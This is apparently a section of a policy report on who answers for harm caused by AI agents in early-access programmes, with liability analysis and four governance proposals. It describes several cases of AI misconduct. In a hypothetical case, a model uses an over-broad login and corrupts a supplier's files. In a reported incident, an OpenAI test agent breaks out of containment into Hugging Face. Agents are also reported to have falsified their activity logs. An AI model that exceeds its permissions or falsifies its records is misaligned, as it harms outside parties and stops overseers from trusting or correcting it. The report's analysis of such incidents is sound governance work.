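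The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use most directly, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model while only staff had access to it. Neither state law provides for this. The proposal would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, during which developers could release several generations of models at the pace of 2026.

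## Who answers for harm, and proposals to settle it

If a model in an early-access programme damages somebody's computers, several companies and a government agency may each have contributed. Contract and negligence law can reach most of the companies, but the injured party must first find out what each did, and much of that information is confidential. Four proposals would make responsibility clearer, though none would guarantee an injured outsider the records it needs to bring a claim.

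### An accident at a water utility

Suppose US officials clear a water utility for access to an unreleased model. The utility hires a contractor to set up a search for flaws in the software that controls its pumps. The contractor connects the model to tools for reading code, running tests and downloading updates from the software's supplier. The download tool uses a login that can also change files on the supplier's server. While following up a suspected flaw, the model uses the login to run a test on the server and corrupts files belonging to 40 other customers. Repairing the damage costs the supplier $3 million.

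| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaved in tests, including any tendency to exceed its instructions | The model's safeguards and the utility's access |
| Contractor | Which tools and logins the model had | The model's permissions and the records of its actions |
| Utility | Which systems it wanted to examine | Whom it hired and what it approved |
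| Government agency | Who had clearance, and perhaps its own test results | Whether the utility got the model early |
| Supplier | Nothing about the model | The security of its own server |

This illustrates the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody clearly answers for it. The accident required both a model inclined to go beyond its task and a login with too much access. The developer was best placed to know about the model's tendency, and the contractor about the login.

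*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, widen such gaps in knowledge. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to developers and users, and relies on developers to pass on what others need to know. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt this is enough when responsibility is so fragmented. In the example, the developer could have warned every customer that the model sometimes exceeds its instructions, and the contractor might still have overlooked the login.

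Parts of this have already happened. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 first went through a customer's exposed system at Modal, a cloud company, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. It used four accounts at four outside services. OpenAI was running the test for itself, with no utility or contractor involved, but the agent still drew in several outside businesses. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

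### Whom the law would reach

The supplier's simplest claim is probably against the utility, because the two have a contract. If the utility broke the contract's terms for using the login, the supplier could make its claim without explaining why the model acted as it did. But the contract may cap compensation. The utility could then try to recover the money from the contractor or the developer, depending on its agreements with them. Such agreements can put the loss on the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its client to bear the losses from an AI agent. Glasswing's contracts are not public, so outsiders do not know how they divide losses.

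The supplier has no contract with the contractor or the developer, so it would have to sue them for negligence and show that they failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil claims over rogue agents to depend on this test, and say that breaches become easier to call foreseeable as they become more frequent. After the incidents of summer 2026, a contractor could hardly argue that nobody expected an agent to leave its assigned system.

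The contractor looks most exposed to liability, since it gave the model a login with more access than the task needed. The utility may share the blame if it approved the setup without checking it. The case against the developer depends on what it learned in testing and whether it passed that on. All three could argue that the supplier should have secured its server better. Many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the parties might argue over whether corrupted files count as property damage.

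The government agency would be hardest to hold accountable. US law generally protects federal agencies from negligence claims over discretionary decisions, which would probably include clearing a partner. The June executive order also creates no enforceable rights. Officials might have to answer to Congress, but Congress would first need to know which partners they had cleared and why.

Computer-crime law does not fit well either. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when its agent breaks into a system. That law requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It considers negligence a better fit, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters and ran capable models in an environment that failed to contain them. Mishcon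 de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* says that Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of such harm.

The EU's new product liability rules do not require proof of fault, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that they update older law for products with digital features. If the accident happened in the EU, the supplier could not claim under them because it is a company, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers only damage to natural persons. A resident who became ill because the pumps failed might be able to claim. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it would not cover the model Glasswing's partners received in April.

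The European Commission withdrew a planned, separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps, including who is responsible for harm during testing. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that centrist parties in the Parliament disagree about reviving such rules.

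### Evidence the supplier cannot see

The supplier can see that somebody used the utility's login to change its files. It may not know that an AI model did it, or that the utility had access to one, because the names of most early-access partners are secret. The developer has the test results, and the contractor has the list of permissions. A court can order them to hand over documents, but the supplier first has to know enough to sue the right company.

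The developer's data may also be deleted before anyone asks for it. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos use for only 30 days, so if the supplier took six weeks to trace the damage, a developer with the same policy might have nothing left to disclose. The contractor's own records may be unreliable too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents falsified their activity logs, and recommend that a separate system record what an agent does.

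Meanwhile the supplier has to decide whether to notify its customers, its insurer and the authorities. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to make that decision before it knows whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test was responsible. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because full information about how companies manage risk is not public. Some of the secrecy is justified, because the records of this accident would probably also describe unfixed flaws in the utility's pumps.

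### Should the duty to assess follow control?

Somebody should have tested the model together with its tools before connecting it to the supplier's server. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the duty to test belongs to whoever controls the complete system, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In the example, that is mainly the contractor, even though the developer built the model.

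Their argument rests on the idea that a capability belongs to the whole system. To test this, they planted nine security flaws in a short program and had a very small model, with fewer parameters than GPT-2, look for them. With conventional security software and handmade aids, the model found all nine. Without those aids, it could not demonstrate any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two. A report crediting the model with all nine would therefore have been badly misleading.

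In a second experiment, on measuring harm, an automated grader counted 40% of attempts to get past Claude Sonnet 4's safeguards as successful, but a person who read those answers found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. For GPT-4o, the grader's figure was 61%, and the reader confirmed 46%. A buyer comparing the grader's figures would have badly underestimated the difference between the two models.

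These results are weak evidence about today's best models. Riegler and colleagues had tuned their tools against the same nine flaws over five versions, which partly explains the perfect score. They did not try a larger model, which might have needed much less help. In the second experiment, only one person checked the answers, although automated graders using a stricter standard also found a large gap. By mid-2026, newer models had replaced both of the models tested.

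At the frontier, the model matters a great deal, as the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed. The surrounding software can also make a large difference. Riegler and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which the same model's success rate on a set of 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the software around it. It is therefore reasonable to require tests of the complete system while continuing to test the model by itself.

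European law already assigns some duties according to who has control. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of its finished product, including parts that others made. But the contractor does not clearly fit any of the AI Act's roles. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power that trained the original. Connecting a model to tools uses no training compute, so it does not trigger those duties.

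Even a careful developer cannot test every combination, and someone with better tools may get more out of the model than the developer did. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers to publish at least their results and test conditions. They accept that this uncertainty is also the best argument for restricting access. They do not say who should pay when a system causes damage. Still, a duty to assess would help the supplier, because a court could ask the contractor for its assessment and treat its absence as a sign of carelessness.

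### Four proposals

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it reveals | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to pause a release | Developers, before general availability | Test results, to a regulator | A government agency |
| Register of decisions | At first, only organisations that volunteer | Who made a decision, whether anyone objected and what happened | Publicity, and later contracts and law |
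| Access tiers | Developers and approved users | Users' identities and activity, to whoever runs access | Loss of access |
| Independent access body | Whoever signs up, unless a law requires it | Undecided | Undecided |

Just Security proposes a power to pause releases, which is the strongest of these proposals against a reckless developer. But it applies only to broad releases, so it would not have prevented the accident. The article suggests that the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could enforce the limit, and considers California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage reasonable. The supplier lost $3 million, far below that damage threshold. The article also suggests licensing the largest training runs. A licence would bind the developer before any partner had the model, but it would not control which login a contractor chose months later.

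Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with publication. An organisation would record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, while a supervisor kept the evidence and the objectors' names. At an AI developer, the supervisor would be an independently funded team inside the company. It could take a concern to a named senior person there, then the board, then an outside body, with a time limit at each step. Developers would also publish how long each new model generation took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it.

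The register of agents is the part of this plan most relevant to the accident. It would list each agent with a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The contractor would have had to compare the purpose "download updates" with a login that could change files, and might have noticed that the login allowed more than the agent needed. The supplier would also have known whom to contact first.

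The EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement for developers' internal operations. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The register would extend this idea to contractors and utilities, but keeping one would be voluntary at first. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect that much of what developers publish will be impossible to check. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption.

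The access tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* take more account of how people use a model. The scheme rates a system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating sets the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

A mediocre model that operates critical infrastructure would therefore belong in the top tier, where users must identify themselves and the operator logs their activity and can revoke access. In the example, those logs would probably show how the files became corrupted, but the scheme gives the supplier no right to see them. Revoking the utility's access would prevent another accident but would not compensate anyone for the first. National AI safety institutes and an international standards body would have to define and administer the tiers, which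 is well beyond what the institutes do now.

The proposal for an independent body to run access programmes is the least developed of the four. Anthropic suggested in April that such a body might take over projects like Glasswing, but did not specify its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a body with five to seven members, none from a company it judges, and no funder providing more than 20% of its money. But it would only judge whether organisations had given proper answers about who controls their AI, and would not choose users or inspect models.

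RUSI asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. A body that chose users would have to settle these questions. It would be most useful to the supplier if it also held the activity logs and had to preserve them after an accident.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise, certify developers that choose to take part. In return for accepting this oversight, developers would be protected from tort claims, such as negligence, when customers misused their models. This protection might attract developers that would ignore a purely voluntary register. But if the law treated the contractor's careless setup as misuse, the supplier would lose its claim against the developer, which is probably the company best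 able to pay.

### What the proposals would cost

Delays for review can matter during early access. The White House's objection to expanding Glasswing kept organisations waiting for about a month, during which attackers could continue looking for flaws. A threshold for pausing releases would hold up safe models if set too low and let dangerous ones through if set too high. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that people who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. A utility manager, for example, might refuse a useful scan because no one would be blamed for an undiscovered flaw.

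Disclosure can create security risks. A decision record may describe a weakness, and an attacker can use a list of who holds which powers to choose whom to target. Publishing only a summary reduces this danger but leaves the supplier without its evidence. As a compromise, a neutral expert could read the full logs and report to the court only what caused the damage.

Large companies would find all of this easier because they already have lawyers and compliance staff, while a small contractor might give up the work if it had to assess every combination of model and tools. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services and lighter rules for less capable models, but concede that large companies would still have an advantage. RUSI adds that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable.

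Restricted access may also conflict with competition law. Madhavi Singh, writing for ProMarket about the original Glasswing group, argues that the programme could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements that restrain trade. Large rivals were sharing technical information in private, and members could secure their products before competitors without access could.

The concern about information sharing is stronger than the concern about excluding rivals. Section 1 requires an agreement, but a company can usually decide alone whom to supply. The public record shows that Anthropic chose the partners, and it doesn't show that the partners agreed to exclude their rivals. An independent body could make the exclusion problem worse if competing companies ran it, because they would decide together who got a model.

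Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it plans to challenge a proposed arrangement. The review could limit what partners share, how long they have exclusive access and what they may use the model for. The department quickly issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate. A letter makes a later case less likely but does not rule one out.
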